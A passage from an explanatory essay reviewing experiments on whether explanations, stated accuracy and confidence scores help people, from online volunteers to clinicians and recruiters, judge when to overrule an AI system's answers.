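Much of the disagreement seems to come from whether people knew enough to notice a mistake. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a study that used the same set-up for several tasks. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI system 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the system also 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. People who were good at the task were probably better at judging when to overrule the system.

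This may be why explanations helped people in Bansal and colleagues' experiment when the system misjudged book reviews. They raised people's accuracy on those reviews by 5 per cent, whereas the same kind of explanation lowered accuracy on misjudged beer reviews. Most people could judge those book reviews correctly by themselves, so they may have noticed the system's obvious mistakes and started to trust it less.

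But someone who knows enough to catch a mistake in an explanation can often answer the question without it. Explanations can help most when an answer is hard to find but easy to check, as in the large mazes. LSAT questions may be a milder case, since a student who can't find the flaw in an argument may recognise it when somebody points it out. Cohen and colleagues suggest the visual puzzles were different because students had to translate a verbal explanation back into shapes, which may have been as much work as solving the puzzle. The two tasks also used different models, so the task alone may not explain the difference.

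Even people who could check an explanation may not bother. Researchers have tried to force people to think, for example by making them wait for the AI system's answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that such methods reduced overreliance in an earlier study, but people also rejected more correct answers. People performed best with the versions of the system they liked and trusted least.

### Whether people use numbers any better

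If explanations often fail, the obvious alternative is to tell people how reliable the system is, but people still tend to prefer their own judgement to that of a more accurate system. Somebody who knows only that a system is right 86 per cent of the time, and who would do little better than guess alone, should accept its answers. Buijsman describes a 2023 experiment in which people judged hotel reviews, saw the answer of a system that was 86 per cent accurate, and could then change their minds. They were right 53.9 per cent of the time, compared with 55.5 per cent for people who had no AI system. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72 per cent of the time.

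In another experiment Buijsman describes, people agreed with a system 81 per cent of the time when researchers told them it was 95 per cent accurate, and 75 per cent of the time when told it was 60 per cent accurate. A 35-point difference in stated accuracy changed agreement by only 6 points. Seeing how the system actually performed changed people's behaviour somewhat more.

A probability for each answer could help more, since it can warn people about particular cases. In an earlier study, Marusich and some of her colleagues found that people made better decisions when told how uncertain a program's output was. In Cohen and colleagues' LSAT experiment, though, students who saw ChatGPT-5's probabilities scored 47.0 per cent, about the same as those who saw only its answers. The model had often given very high probabilities to wrong answers, so the probabilities were little use as a warning.

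The alternative to an explanation is therefore a number that people also use badly. A fair experiment would give some people a well-tested error rate for cases like theirs, others an explanation, and others both. Bansal and colleagues came close to this by showing the system's confidence to everyone who got its help, and found that adding explanations brought no significant improvement.

### From volunteers to experts

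Most of these experiments used students or people recruited online, who had no lasting stake in the answer and often spent a minute or less on each question. An expert might do better with explanations because she knows more and because a mistake could harm someone. But she also has less time, and years of experience may have made her reluctant to take advice from a machine.

The trials with professionals aren't much more encouraging. In Jabbour and colleagues' trial, heat maps gave clinicians no clear protection against a biased model, even though the clinicians knew a great deal about X-rays. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time working alone, 87.7 per cent with an AI system's predictions, and 88.5 per cent when they also saw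 which parts of the scan had influenced its output. The last increase was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7 per cent, as having a low risk of bias.

Expertise can also make people worse at using a good system. Buijsman describes a study in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters with an 85 per cent accurate system did worse than those with a 75 per cent accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort. More experienced recruiters did better than less experienced ones with the weaker system but worse with the stronger one, because they were more likely to think for themselves. The study didn't test explanations, but it suggests that they could have opposite effects on experts and novices, since novices who accept everything need a reason to doubt the system and experts who trust only themselves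 may need a reason to agree with it.

None of these trials lasted long enough for people to get to know the system. After a year with the same program, a radiologist might learn what its heat maps tend to look like when it is wrong, even if they meant little to her in the first week, or she might just as easily stop looking at them.

Experiments also include far more mistakes than most people would tolerate in a working system. The AI system was wrong on 40 per cent of Cohen and colleagues' questions and 50 per cent of Warren and colleagues' claims. Researchers do this to keep trials to a practical size. If a diagnostic program is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, a trial would need about 5,000 cases to include 100 mistakes. But a doctor who sees a mistake every few minutes has more reason to read the explanations carefully than one who sees a mistake once a week.
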